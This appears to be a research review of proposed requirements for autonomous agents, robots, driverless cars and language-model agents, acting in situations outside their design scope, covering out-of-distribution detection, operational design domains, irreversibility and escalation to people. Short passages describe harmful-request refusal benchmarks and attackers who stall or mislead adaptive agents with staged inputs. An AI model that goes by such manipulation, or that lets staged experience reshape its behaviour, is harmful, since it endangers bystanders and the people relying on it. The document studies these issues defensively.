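# Requirements for Agents That Must Act Safely in Situations They Were Not Designed For

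## Situations outside an agent's design scope

An artificial agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. Examples include warehouse robots, self-driving cars and language models that can operate software tools. An agent's builders make assumptions about where it will work, what it will encounter and what it will be able to do. Some of these assumptions are written in a specification, while others are left out because nobody noticed making them. A chess program's assumptions always hold because the board and the rules never change. In an open world, where no one can list all possible objects, rules and events in advance, some assumption will eventually fail, and the agent must then act without a rule that anyone has reason to trust.

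Researchers have worked on parts of this problem under several names, including out-of-distribution detection in machine learning and open-world learning in robotics. In *Requirements for Recognition and Rapid Response to Unfamiliar Events*, Wray, Jones and Laird (2025) treat these parts as one problem of agent design and list eight requirements for a solution, from surviving the first encounter to learning quickly from it. The paper offers an analysis and a proposal but no implementation, and it starts from a simple model of how an agent decides.

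### From observation to action

Sensors give the agent observations of the current state, S. A simple agent maps these straight to an action. A more capable agent first derives internal features from them, a step that Wray and colleagues call elaboration. Lane-keeping software in a car, for example, might derive "lane marking" from the pixels of a camera image, "lane" from two markings, and "drifting left" from the lane and the car's own position. The observations and the derived features together make up the elaborated situation, Sₑ. A policy, the rule for choosing an action in a given situation, then maps Sₑ to an action, A.

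In this model, the policy can come from reinforcement learning (training by reward), planning, human instruction or rules written by an engineer. So the problem that follows is not limited to neural networks.

An agent in a realistic deployment could meet infinitely many situations, but its developers have finite money and training time. The developers must make assumptions about the application, and these limit what the sensors can register, which actions the agent has and which features it can build. For example, a team developing a self-driving car for North America may reasonably train it to drive only on the right. The design scope consists of the situations that fit all these assumptions, including the unstated ones.

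Finite development can prepare an agent for infinitely many situations, but only by assuming some regularity in the world, and that assumption can fail. A thermostat's rule handles every temperature between two given ones, without anyone testing them all, by assuming that switching on the heater warms the room. This may stop being true if the heater breaks or someone leaves a window open in winter.

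### Three ways to leave the design scope

Wray and colleagues sort out-of-design-scope situations by the part of the decision process that lets the agent down.

In an out-of-distribution situation, the agent's features still apply, but their values fall in a range or combination that the agent never met in training. For example, a car trained on roads with speed limits below 100 mph may receive a task that requires driving well above that. Speed, distance and curvature still mean the same thing, but the car has no action it can rely on at such values. Wray and colleagues describe this as a case in which the policy recommends no action. That description doesn't quite fit many learned policies, because a neural network returns some output for any input of the right format, so the policy still recommends an action, even though it is unfounded.

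A situation can also depend on a feature that the designers left out. For example, a camera-based lane-follower that has never been trained on or exposed to snow might be used on a snowy road. The camera may well record enough to steer by, such as ruts from earlier cars, a row of marker poles, or the edge of a ploughed bank, and a person would use these. The software has no feature for any of them because its builders provided for painted lines, so even a faultless rule for keeping between two lines has no lines to use. The software may also misclassify the edge of a rut as a line and apply the rule to it.

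The most severe limit is what an agent's sensors can detect. An agent driving on roads near an active volcano may have no sensor that distinguishes lava from rock. It will then consider steering around lava exactly as it considers steering around rocks, and longer deliberation cannot help because the agent lacks the information to tell them apart. That information would have to come from another source, such as a heat sensor or a radio warning.

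These cases are less sharply separated than the examples suggest. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, use "out-of-distribution" as an umbrella term for anomalies, novelties and unknown classes. One cause they describe is covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes while the probability of each label given the input, p(y|x), stays the same. This happens when a vision model trained on daytime images is used at night. A dusting of snow might cause the same kind of shift for the lane-follower, since the markings are still visible and more images of them would help. Under ten centimetres of snow, no markings are visible, so the system needs different features. Wray and colleagues use the term more narrowly, which preserves this distinction. They also observe that reinforcement-learning research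 has concentrated on the out-of-distribution case and paid much less attention to missing features and missing senses.

### The declared domain of a driving system

Driving standards have a related concept, the operational design domain. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body, takes its definition from SAE J3016, an engineering standard for driving automation. The domain is the set of operating conditions for which a driving system or one of its features was specifically designed, including weather, geography, time of day and road type. An ontology entry titled *operational design domain* gives the example of a feature designed only for well-maintained, access-controlled freeways with good lane markings, in slow traffic and fair weather. If the lane-follower had that domain, a snowy road would violate two of its conditions, fair weather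 and good lane markings.

Declaring an agent's design domain is becoming a legal duty. A UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Under the draft, manufacturers must describe a vehicle's geographic limits, the road types and speed limits, the weather and lighting, and the other road users it will meet, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

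The manufacturer declares the operational design domain, whereas the design scope depends on every assumption built into the agent, including undeclared ones. Hodge and colleagues draw the relation as three nested regions: W is everything the system could possibly experience, C is the declared domain, and M is the part of that domain that the learned model adequately captures. For a car developed for Europe, a Chinese traffic sign lies outside C. A rare European sign that appears in only a few training images lies inside C but outside M. M also has holes, where the model failed to learn a particular European sign even though data were available, for instance because the developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score. In both European cases, the car is inside its declared domain but has no policy for the sign.

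An agent can also leave its design domain without becoming less able to act. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) describes a hypothetical domain that ends where network delay exceeds 250 milliseconds or humidity reaches 90 per cent. A car operating near those values would repeatedly leave and re-enter the domain, even though its ability to drive might not change.

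Careful drafting can narrow the mismatch, but probably not remove it. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) states that declared domains necessarily remain approximations of real conditions. A deeper reason, given in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), is that in most cases engineers turn to machine learning precisely because they cannot specify the domain well, and let the model learn from examples instead. For example, a document can require "good lane markings", but the network needs a certain range of images, and the two boundaries do not always match.

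### Open tasks for language-model agents

The builders of an agent that works through text and software tools make assumptions about what a request means, which documents count, which procedures the agent may use and who has the authority to approve the result. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) defines closed and open task episodes in a way that fits this setting. It describes an episode by the user's request, its context, the available actions, the body of evidence, the institution's rules and the history of the interaction. An episode is closed to the extent that the conditions for valid action are settled beforehand, and open to the extent that the agent must settle them while the episode runs.

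They divide what remains unsettled into meaning, evidence, method and authority, and measure each by a closure gap:

Cᵢ = 1 − Pr(dimension i is specified well enough for the actions in question),

where the probability depends on the history so far and on what the agent has already pinned down. A gap of zero means that the question is settled. The more severe the possible consequences of an action, the smaller the gaps must be before the agent may take it.

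The running example is the request "Rebook the trip because the vendor moved the meeting." A solver built for closed tasks would search for flights and choose one. An open-world agent must first find out which traveller, trip and meeting time the request concerns. It must use airline data less than 15 minutes old and the current travel policy. It may hold a fare, but it may act alone only on a domestic trip in the same cabin with a fare difference of no more than 200. It must refer anything international to a person.

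An agent leaves its design scope when an open episode turns on an unsettled condition that its builders did not provide for. If the meeting time is missing and the agent asks for it because its builders foresaw that gap and wrote a rule for it, the agent is still within scope. Cases outside the scope closely resemble the driving examples. An agent with no feature for visa rules may route a traveller through a country she cannot enter, much as the lane-follower drives on with no concept of ruts. An outdated policy document with no date or version number looks exactly like the current one, as lava looks like rock.

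Armesto and Kolb use the term "misclosure" for cases where an answer would pass a test of competence but nobody could properly approve it, for example because it rests on a stale document. This should worry anyone who judges an agent by the quality of its answers, since a correct itinerary doesn't show that the agent was entitled to book it. Their framework is conceptual. They also hypothesize that on very open tasks, settling the conditions works better than letting the model search for longer, but they leave testing this to others.

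### Why such situations recur

Marron, Limonad and colleagues (2020) argue in *Expecting the Unexpected* that thorough preparation cannot eliminate unforeseen situations. By "unexpected" they mean, roughly, that a system either has no representation of the kind of thing it meets, or has one but cannot connect it at run time to the thing in front of it. The lane-follower fails in the first way because it has no concept of a rut. An example of the second would be a sign so dirty that the software cannot match it to any sign it can represent.

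Their argument has three main premises. One is that people keep inventing things after a system is in service. Developers can send out updates, but only after somebody has noticed the new object, and owners may not install them. This premise is hard to dispute for machines that stay in use for many years.

Another reason agents face situations outside their design scope is that successful systems spread across the world, into places their developers did not know or consider. This reason is logically weaker because, although companies habitually expand, they can decline to sell somewhere.

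The remaining premise is that events the developers overlooked will not only happen but happen together. The number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of conditions. Thirty conditions that can each be present or absent give more than a billion combinations, too many to test one by one. But this number proves little by itself, because most combinations are harmless. Rain and a parked van, for example, require nothing together that they don't require separately. Supporting the premise requires cases in which an otherwise sound response to one event goes wrong because of another.

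In December 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's own account, explains that its driverless cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop and sometimes ask for confirmation that their choice is safe. That had worked in smaller outages. On the day of the blackout, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals and sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed. Some cars waited for answers, and the delays added to congestion on streets that were already jammed. Waymo eventually paused its service in the area. The designers had foreseen dark signals and had a procedure for doubtful cases, but they had not prepared for thousands of dark signals at the same time.

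Marron and colleagues add two more reasons. Developers sometimes leave out unlikely events to save time and money, and rely on things like help from people nearby. Attackers look for what the developers left out, so a situation that would almost never arise by accident can arise as often as an attacker chooses to cause it.

Their conclusion that there will always be unpredicted events may not hold for one robot in one locked room, but it is close to certain for a large fleet over many years. The argument doesn't give a rate, however. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one mile in ten million brings a situation outside the design scope. A fleet that had driven 100 million driverless miles would have met about ten of them. Waymo said it had passed that distance by the time of the blackout. Testing doesn't remove the problem either. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*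 (2026) acknowledges that nobody can enumerate every conceivable driving situation, and asks instead that test cases cover all essential scenarios in the original design. Tests drawn from the design will tend to omit the same situations the design omitted.

### Restriction and broad training

Much of current safety practice aims to keep an agent within the conditions where its assumptions hold. Under guidance from the University of York, developers should show that a vehicle operates safely within defined conditions, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. If they cannot show this sufficiently, they may need to define further restrictions.

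A 2026 Waymo recall is an example of restriction. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio slowed down at a flooded stretch of road and then drove into the water, The Next Web (2026) reported. Nobody was hurt. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*. As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed the approved scope of operation from 20 April through weather-related controls and changes to its maps while it worked on a permanent repair, according to the recall report held by the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2026).

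This case supports restriction as a quick way to reduce risk, since setting a new boundary takes less time than developing new software. But Waymo tightened its boundary after a car had already entered the water. It also could not exclude flooded roads directly, because nobody knows in advance which roads will flood, so it excluded conditions in which a flooded high-speed road was more likely. Any such proxy will keep cars off some dry roads and may let them onto a flooded one.

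Conditions can also change inside the boundary, as when the San Francisco blackout hit streets where Waymo was fully permitted to drive. A boundary also does not help if the agent crosses it without noticing. According to *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, it may be "a matter of luck" whether a driving system can still bring itself to a safe stop if it has left its domain undetected and then suffers an error.

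The most ambitious systems cannot, by definition, be restricted to a limited domain. *Road Vehicles*, the international specification for operational design domains, applies mainly to automation levels 3 and 4, at which a system drives itself under limited conditions. At level 5 the domain is unlimited, so C equals W in the notation of Hodge and colleagues, and every gap in the model falls within the domain where the system's makers have promised safety.

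The opposite approach is to broaden the agent's knowledge until little remains unfamiliar. Wray and colleagues briefly reject this, arguing that broad knowledge alone cannot meet their requirement that an agent adapt to the open world, where no one can assume that learned policy knowledge is complete and correct. They are right that broad knowledge offers no guarantee, but they dismiss the method too quickly. A defender of broad training need not promise completeness, and can argue instead that training on enough snow, floods and blackouts makes the remaining surprises so rare that society should accept them, as it does with human drivers.

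How well broad training protects an agent depends on what the agent lacks. It should help most where the features fit and only experience is missing, as with the car above 100 mph. It can also supply missing features. For example, a model trained on winter roads from many countries may well learn to follow ruts. Broad training helps much less when the agent lacks a sense, though an agent with wide general knowledge might at least infer from a map that it is near a volcano and treat every dark rock as a possible hazard. Training also cannot include objects that nobody has invented yet. Hodge and colleagues add that some data are too expensive or too dangerous to collect. Dangerous situations are also where an untested policy can do the most harm.

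Broad competence also changes how people use an agent. Wray and colleagues note that an agent with more general or open-ended tasks is more likely to meet situations outside its design scope. For example, people will use a lane-following vehicle in winter only if it can handle snow, and someone will eventually drive such a vehicle across a frozen lake, which it was not designed for.

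## The eight requirements and how they were derived

Restricting an agent or training it broadly will not keep it inside its design scope forever, so Wray and colleagues propose giving it a second way to choose actions. The enhanced agent keeps its ordinary policy, which works from the elaborated situation, Sₑ. It also adds features to Sₑ that make sense in any domain, such as how new or urgent the situation is. A second policy maps this richer description, Sₑ′, to a general or default action. For the lane-follower on a snowy road, Sₑ contains no lane, but Sₑ′ might add "unfamiliar" and "urgent", and the default action might be to slow down.

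For now, Wray and colleagues assume that Sₑ′ adds features to Sₑ but never removes any. If the software has mistaken the edge of a rut for a lane marking, the false lane therefore stays in the description and the ordinary policy keeps returning an action. They do not settle which policy the agent should follow in such a case.

Such an agent must perform four functions. Recognition is noticing that the situation lies outside the design scope. Characterisation is working out what has changed and how it affects the agent's safety, options and goals. Default action is what the agent does when it has no policy it can trust, and learning prepares it for the next time. The eight requirements, R1 to R8, state how well the agent must perform these functions and under what conditions. The table uses Wray and colleagues' names for the requirements. The last column, added for this report, lists the functions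 each requirement mainly affects.

| Requirement | What the agent must do | Functions affected |
|---|---|---|
| R1. Survive (typically) in fail-hard environments | Generally avoid outcomes that end the agent, in places where a single failure can destroy it or cause serious damage. It may not adapt by repeated failure. | Default action, learning |
| R2. Perform in environments with irreversible dynamics | Keep making progress, although it often cannot recover resources or time, or reverse physical changes. | Default action |
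| R3. Scale to long-duration complex multi-objective tasks | Handle objectives on different timescales, objectives that are complex to specify (such as obeying laws), and many objectives at once, some of them in conflict. | Characterisation, default action |
| R4. Mitigate partial observability | Compensate for sensors that give only a partial view of the situation. | Recognition, characterisation |
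| R5. Adapt to the open world | Learn new strategies and change existing ones, without assuming a closed and unchanging environment. | Learning |
| R6. Adapt at any timescale | React quickly when the situation demands it, and think for longer when that is appropriate. | Recognition, characterisation, default action |
| R7. Persevere with zero-shot adaptation | Respond to a situation the first time it arises, with no practice, and persist with the mission meanwhile. | Default action |
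| R8. Improve efficiently | Get better quickly, after a few exposures, because the situation may recur and poor responses can be costly. | Learning |

Suppose a driverless forklift with a raised load approaches a pool of oil, and its software has no feature for spills. It has to notice the pool before driving into it (R6, any timescale), even if a stack of pallets hides half of it (R4, partial observability). Braking hard might tip the load onto someone (R1, survival and serious damage), and the forklift cannot repair a smashed load (R2, irreversibility). It has other deliveries to make and fire exits to keep clear (R3, many objectives). It should look for another route to the loading bay now, without having practised on spills (R7, perseverance), and after one or two spills it should handle them well (R5 and R8, adaptation and efficient improvement).

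No requirement deals solely with recognizing an unfamiliar situation, although everything else depends on it. Wray and colleagues mention detection only when explaining R6, where they say that an agent must detect an event and limit the harm before it is too late to react. They set no limit on false alarms. A forklift that treated every unfamiliar shadow as a spill would deliver little, but it would violate the requirements only indirectly, by failing to persevere.

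### What the citations support

Wray and colleagues say in one sentence that they derived the eight requirements from analyses by others and from their own experience with general intelligent agents. They do not show the steps. The one analysis they name as an example is *Autonomous Forklifts* (2025), a review of driverless forklifts by Fraifer, Coleman and colleagues.

Fraifer and colleagues searched five academic databases and reviewed sensors, object detection and complete systems for forklifts, both in research and on the market. Their review gives good evidence that the conditions behind some of the requirements occur in real workplaces. They list hidden objects, moving surroundings and changing light among the problems for a forklift's perception, which supports R4 (partial observability). They also describe a design that uses sensors mounted in the building to prevent collisions at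 blind corners, which is a practical way to meet R4. For R3 (many objectives), they describe routing software that changes priorities and routes to keep forklifts from colliding. They call the working environment dynamic and safety-critical, which fits R1 (survival).

But evidence that a condition exists doesn't show how well an agent must cope with it. A survey of forklift perception is also an odd basis for R7 (first encounters) and R8 (efficient improvement), because these depend on how often an agent meets a situation rather than on what its sensors can detect.

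All the requirements except R3, R4 and R8 also have a citation of their own. Wray and colleagues cite an article by Kejriwal and colleagues on open-world learning for R1 and R5 (the open world), and work by Haider and colleagues on out-of-distribution detection in reinforcement learning for R6 (any timescale). The citations for R2 and R7 instead document assumptions that Wray and colleagues reject. For R2 (irreversibility), they cite a textbook by Russell and Norvig on "safely explorable" state spaces, in which an agent can try things without getting stuck. For R7, they cite a review by Khetarpal and colleagues for the view that a continually learning agent needs to experience a situation several times.

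Cited work directly backs three requirements, the forklift review lends some support to R3 and R4, and the rest depend on argument and experience. The lack of citations hardly matters for some of them, since it is obvious, for example, that sensors have a limited view. R8 is more open to dispute. Wray and colleagues say that "muddling through" later encounters is unacceptable, but how much muddling an owner can tolerate depends on how serious each mistake is.

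### Starting from the environment

Two of the three authors, Laird and Wray, had already derived a list of requirements more systematically in *Cognitive Architecture Requirements for Achieving AGI* (2010). They began with eight characteristics of the environments, tasks and agents that matter for human-level intelligence. They treated these as influences on how an agent should behave, and from them derived twelve requirements for a cognitive architecture, the part of an intelligent system that stays the same from task to task. They hypothesized that all twelve were necessary, but did not assume they were sufficient.

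*Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) reprinted both lists with small changes. The characteristics include a dynamic environment, limited computing resources and a long, continuous existence. The requirements include support for both bounded and unbounded deliberation, and incremental learning during operation. It's easy to see how the first list could lead to the second. The world may change before an agent with limited computing power has finished thinking, so the agent needs to be able to stop and answer in time, which is close to R6 (any timescale). An agent that exists for years can't wait for its builders to retrain it after every surprise, so it has to learn while operating, which is close to R8 (efficient improvement).

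The method derives each requirement from a characteristic, so someone who doubts a requirement can check whether the characteristic is real and then whether the requirement follows from it. The 2025 list merges these two steps. "Fail-hard", "irreversible" and "open world" describe the environment, while "survive", "perform" and "adapt" describe what the agent must do. Each requirement joins a description to a demand, with no argument for the connection.

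None of the eight characteristics or twelve requirements in the older lists concerns damage or mistakes that an agent cannot undo, so R1 (survival) and R2 (irreversibility) are new. R5 is based on openness, which Adams and colleagues added in 2012 so that no agent could rely solely on a ready-made catalogue of the things and events it might meet.

Langley (2019), in *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents*, starts from a problem whose inputs are an agent architecture, expertise that works acceptably in some range of environments, and limited experience of an environment where sudden, unannounced changes have made the agent perform worse. The agent must find out when the changes occurred and what revised expertise will restore acceptable performance. Langley's example is an underwater vehicle built for shallow coastal water that enters a new region, where unfamiliar kelp can foul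 its propellers, strong currents can drag it off course, and chemicals near a volcanic vent can damage its batteries.

Langley derives four components from this problem. A performance element uses existing expertise to pursue the agent's goals. A monitoring element compares observations with expectations and detects anomalies, for example that the vehicle keeps veering to the right. A diagnostic element locates the fault in the agent's expertise and considers possible causes, such as a cross-current or a misaligned propeller. A repair element revises the part at fault, perhaps by replacing a controller with one that allows for currents. The agent needs monitoring because it must find out when the world has changed, and it needs diagnosis and repair because it must find out what to revise.

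The limits in the problem statement also rule out some methods. Because the agent has little experience of the changed environment, it cannot use reinforcement learning that needs millions of runs. Since only part of the world has changed, relearning everything would waste time.

Langley's monitoring, diagnosis and repair closely match recognition, characterisation and learning. Default action has no counterpart in his work, because his performance element relies on the expertise that has just become unreliable. Langley assumes that the changes are fairly stable and asks for long-term learning rather than short-term adaptation, so he doesn't cover what the vehicle should do during the minutes when kelp is winding round its propeller and the diagnosis is still running. He says that a fully autonomous vehicle would adapt quickly enough to prevent disaster and continue its mission, but he doesn't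 include that standard in the formal problem. Wray and colleagues' main advance on his work is to turn that standard into requirements.

Langley drew on SAIL-ON, a research programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. In a later paper, *Constraints on Theories of Open-World Learning* (Langley, 2022), Langley credits the programme with introducing this class of problems. According to Langley, it distinguished nine kinds of novelty: in object classes, object attributes, representations, relations, interactions, capabilities, environment, goals and context. It also tentatively ranked them by difficulty. Based on this ranking, Langley hypothesises that an agent will recover more easily from new kinds of objects than from changes in how things interact or in what the agent itself can do.

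R5 (the open world) would be more specific if it listed the nine kinds. A developer could currently claim to meet it by showing that a robot copes with a few new objects. With the list, a tester could ask for evidence on each kind, although an event that fits none of them may still occur.

### Starting from a job or a hazard

Researchers can also derive requirements from a job that people already do. In *Requirements for General Intelligence*, Bieger and Thórisson (2018) survey published lists, including Laird and Wray's, and complain that most rest on their authors' intuitions. They analyse air traffic control instead, mainly the task of keeping arriving aircraft safely apart. Major errors are unacceptable in this job, its rules can change from day to day, and controllers will accept automation only in small steps. They reason that if human controllers can do the job, a machine able to learn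 anything a human can must also meet the job's demands.

They arrive at 19 requirements in four groups: ways of learning, cumulative learning, flexibility and understandability. Several resemble items on the 2025 list, with robustness to change close to R5, handling time to R6, and learning from very few examples to R8. Others, which have no equivalent among the eight, require the system to identify its own limitations and notify a person when its confidence is low. They also require that users can switch off individual tasks, that people can read and trace the system's decisions, and that its functions are small enough for someone to verify.

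This derivation is easier to check because anyone can compare it with the job, but it has weaknesses too. The argument from human ability doesn't justify legibility, which for Bieger and Thórisson means expressing what the system has learned in something like program code or rules. Aviation authorities certify human controllers even though they cannot express their own skills this way. The need for legibility comes from people's reluctance to trust a machine. Also, an air traffic controller is always on hand to receive a warning, whereas Langley's underwater vehicle may have nobody to notify.

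Safety engineers usually work backwards from hazards. In *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues (2024) report on a week-long seminar of specialists from aviation, the car industry and machine learning. They write that engineers of conventional systems organise requirements as a tree and demand stronger evidence for a component when its failure could cause a more severe hazard. The participants agreed that "unknown unknowns" will always be unavoidable for autonomous systems in the real world. One group said that for a system built partly from machine-learning components to detect obstacles dependably, it must, among other things, detect when it is "out of bounds" and have a strategy for that case.

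The University of York's guidance for autonomous systems, SACE, contains much the same pair of demands, detection followed by a safe state. People who started from accidents and people who started from general intelligence therefore both support recognition and default action. Neither source's pair includes finishing the job. A driverless car that pulled over safely every time it left its intended operating conditions would meet both pairs, but Wray and colleagues would fault it under R7 (perseverance). The seminar also treated disagreement between a safety monitor and a learned component as an open problem. Wray and colleagues leave the same question unsettled for an agent with two policies.

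*Regret Dominates Surprise* (Almohammadi, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) applies requirements engineering to AI agents, including those built on language models. Its method helps engineers decide before deployment when an agent may carry on, when it must reflect and when it must hand over to a person. The method uses two signals, surprise and regret. Surprise is a flag that switches on when an observation differs by more than a set margin from every outcome the engineers anticipated. Regret concerns whether another available action would have been safer. In workshops, the engineers describe situations in which the agent could do its job and still cause harm, and name the better action. For example, an agent in a care home might speak to a resident who is struggling to stand, when it should have called a carer.

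While the agent runs, software calculates a regret score:

DRI = min(1, P × S / T)

P equals 0.1e^(0.15n), where n is the number of recent prompts from the agent, so each new prompt raises P by more than the last. S combines slow responses, refusals and abandoned interactions. T is the user's remaining trust, which starts at 1 and falls as regret accumulates. In one example, a resident takes 15 seconds to acknowledge a prompt instead of the expected five, which helps bring S to 1.58. After two unanswered prompts, with T at 0.8, the score is about 0.27 and the agent carries on. After five, with T at 0.6, the score is about 0.56, just below the standard threshold of 0.6. At that threshold the agent must interrupt what it is doing or switch to a fail-safe setting, and at a higher, critical threshold it must hand over to a person. When surprise comes with a low score, the agent takes milder steps,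 such as slowing down or asking for more information.

Regret takes priority over surprise because surprise depends on a sensor that can fail unnoticed, while regret is calculated from interaction logs. In 100 simulated runs with a frozen sensor, the full method never failed silently, while a version that relied on the sensor did so in 96 per cent of runs. This is weak evidence because the logs were synthetic and a method that only reads a sensor was almost certain to do badly once that sensor was frozen.

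Almohammadi and colleagues also applied the score to recordings of language models attempting 208 scenarios from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 84.1 per cent of the scenarios, and counting those the method would have blocked raised the share to 90.9 per cent. The share barely changed for five models that had refused fewer than 7 per cent. The researchers set a severity weight for each category of harm in this test, but an agent in a truly unforeseen situation would have no category label to base a weight on.

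The care-home score mostly tracks how people respond to the agent, so a danger that doesn't change their responses will not raise it. The researchers also adapt the score to a car's navigation signals, but their example is a passenger's comfort in fast corners, which a designer can easily foresee. The method is more useful here as an example of how to write a requirement, because it specifies a number, a response and a person who takes over from the agent.

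### Necessity and overlap

Most of the eight requirements that Wray and colleagues call necessary are necessary only for some agents. R1 (survival) and R2 (irreversibility) matter little for a coding agent that works on a backed-up copy of a program, but matter a great deal once it can change the live system. R3 (many objectives) hardly applies to a machine with one short task. R8 (efficient improvement) adds nothing for a probe that makes a single descent to the sea floor, unless it passes what it learns to other probes. R4 (partial observability) and R6 (any timescale) apply to almost any agent, since every sensor has limits and time always passes.

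The list would be more precise if each requirement began with the condition that makes it necessary, as in "If a single mistake can destroy the agent or cause serious damage, the agent must not rely on trial and error." This would restore the separation between characteristic and requirement that Laird and Wray used in 2010, and developers could see which items to drop. Wray and colleagues could reply that they have general agents in mind, which will sooner or later face all these conditions. That is fair for a household robot expected to do anything, but less so for the forklift.

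Some requirements overlap. Every fail-hard environment (R1) is also an irreversible one (R2), because destruction can't be undone. The list still needs both because they require different behavior. The forklift could satisfy R1 by standing still all day, but R2 requires it to keep working while its battery drains and its deadlines pass.

R5 (the open world) and R8 are harder to separate. An agent that improves quickly after a few exposures must already be able to change its strategies, which is most of what R5 requires. R5 adds that the world will keep changing, so a lesson learned last year may now be wrong. An agent that learns quickly but never discards outdated lessons can still fail R5.

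R7 has the opposite problem, since it combines two demands that an agent can meet separately: responding adequately without practice, and persevering. A drone that meets strange weather for the first time and flies safely home has responded adequately, but it hasn't persevered. Another drone might persevere and fly into the storm, which would not be an adequate response. Splitting R7 would let a tester give the first drone credit for its response. Wray and colleagues also refer to perseverance as R8 when assessing one existing method, apparently by mistake.

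Meeting each requirement separately would not be enough. Laird and Wray, as quoted by Adams and colleagues, warned in 2010 that an architecture that meets some requirements may not extend to the others without losing those it already meets. For example, an agent trained to continue when something unexpected happens could easily become worse at knowing when to stop.

### What the list leaves out

Wray and colleagues open their paper with three informal aims for an agent in an unfamiliar situation. It should survive, have minimal impact on other people, other agents and the environment, and act so that it can resume its tasks when this is feasible and appropriate. Survival became R1 and resuming the task became part of R7, but minimal impact on others is not one of the numbered requirements.

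R1 mentions damage to the environment as a reason why trial and error is unacceptable, but the behaviour it requires is avoiding "agent-terminating outcomes". Suppose a delivery drone with a failing rotor can reach only a lake or a crowded square. A strict reading of R1 favours landing in the square because that would probably save the drone, even though it might injure someone.

The list has no separate requirement to keep bystanders safe. R3 could cover their safety as one of the agent's many objectives, and its explanation even mentions interpreting laws, but the builders would have to remember to include that objective and describe it well enough for a situation they had not imagined. Such descriptions are most likely to fail in situations outside the design scope. The omission also matters in practice because Wray and colleagues judge existing methods against the list, so a method that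 protected the agent by endangering a bystander could pass.

Human oversight is also missing from the eight requirements. Wray and colleagues say that unfamiliar situations demand autonomy, and an agent out of radio contact has no alternative. But many agents have people nearby. Fraifer and colleagues describe an experimental forklift that gives up control when someone climbs into its cab and resumes control only after the person leaves. Contact with a person is also part of the designs described by Bieger and Thórisson and by Almohammadi and colleagues. A ninth requirement might be that an agent must ask for help when help can arrive in time, and must let a person take over. It could not replace R6 (any timescale), since people may answer too late, as happened to some of Waymo's cars in the San Francisco blackout.

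None of the eight requirements addresses people who want the agent to fail. R5 (the open world) covers changes in the environment, but an attacker also reacts to what the agent does. If thieves learn that a delivery robot stops whenever it sees something unfamiliar, they can stop it with a painted sheet. R8 (efficient improvement) adds another vulnerability, because an agent that changes its behaviour after a few experiences can learn the wrong lesson from a few staged ones. Such an agent needs some way to check where its experience came from.

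The requirements are also hard to verify. Wray and colleagues say agents should "generally" avoid fatal outcomes, scale "gracefully" and improve "quickly", but attach no figures to these words. Troubitsyna and colleagues want engineers to attach metrics to specific requirements. Almohammadi and colleagues show how such requirements can be checked. They write five rules in a formal logic, including one that a critical regret score must always lead to escalation, and check simulated runs against them. With thresholds up to 0.7, every run obeyed all five rules. With a threshold of 0.8, two of the rules held in only 1 per cent of runs, so the check found a bad setting before anyone used it.

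Figures of this kind are harder to set for situations that nobody has described. Wray and colleagues recognise this and call for new methods of generating such situations for tests. Until those methods exist, a developer can still set some limits in advance, such as how long a forklift may take to stop after it flags something as unfamiliar.

Finally, the list does not rank the requirements. In the opening aims, an agent resumes its task only "when feasible and apt". R7 drops that condition, so the agent should persist with its mission during the first encounter. Langley, by contrast, asks whether an exploration drone with damaged rotors should revise its motives, as an injured runner might take up coaching. Someone has to decide in advance how much risk a mission justifies, because the drone over the square will have only seconds.

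## Surviving the first encounter when mistakes cannot be undone

Survival in fail-hard environments (R1) and performance despite irreversible changes (R2) both concern mistakes that an agent cannot make up for later. Researchers usually define such mistakes with a Markov decision process. In this model, an agent in state s takes action a, receives reward r(s, a), and moves to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a).

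A trap is a state from which no policy can regain acceptable performance. A wrecked forklift is in a trap, and so is an undamaged one that has shut itself in a storeroom where nobody will look. Wray and colleagues state R1 and R2 only in words, but both can be expressed in this model. R1 limits the probability that the agent ever enters a trap through destruction or serious damage. R2 requires a total reward close to what a competent policy would earn from the same start, in an environment that contains both traps and smaller permanent losses, such as spent fuel.

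Under R2, an agent cannot assume that its environment is safely explorable, meaning that it can still reach a goal from every state it can get into. Much of reinforcement learning theory makes a stronger assumption, ergodicity, which means that from any state, some policy eventually reaches any other state. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) criticize researchers for presenting ergodicity as a harmless technicality when it rarely holds in interesting practical problems. For example, a robot helicopter that crashes while learning to fly can't recover on its own.

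Whether a state is a trap also depends on whether someone nearby can help. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes environments where the agent has an extra action that calls a person to bring it back. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot arm that has pushed an object off a table. Its algorithm learns to detect and avoid such states, and asks for help if the agent enters one anyway. A person can pick up the object, so the robot is only delayed, but no one can undo a collision with a pedestrian.

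### Two untried actions

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) shows the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two actions and has tried neither. One leads to high reward forever, the other to low reward forever, and nothing in the starting state indicates which is which.

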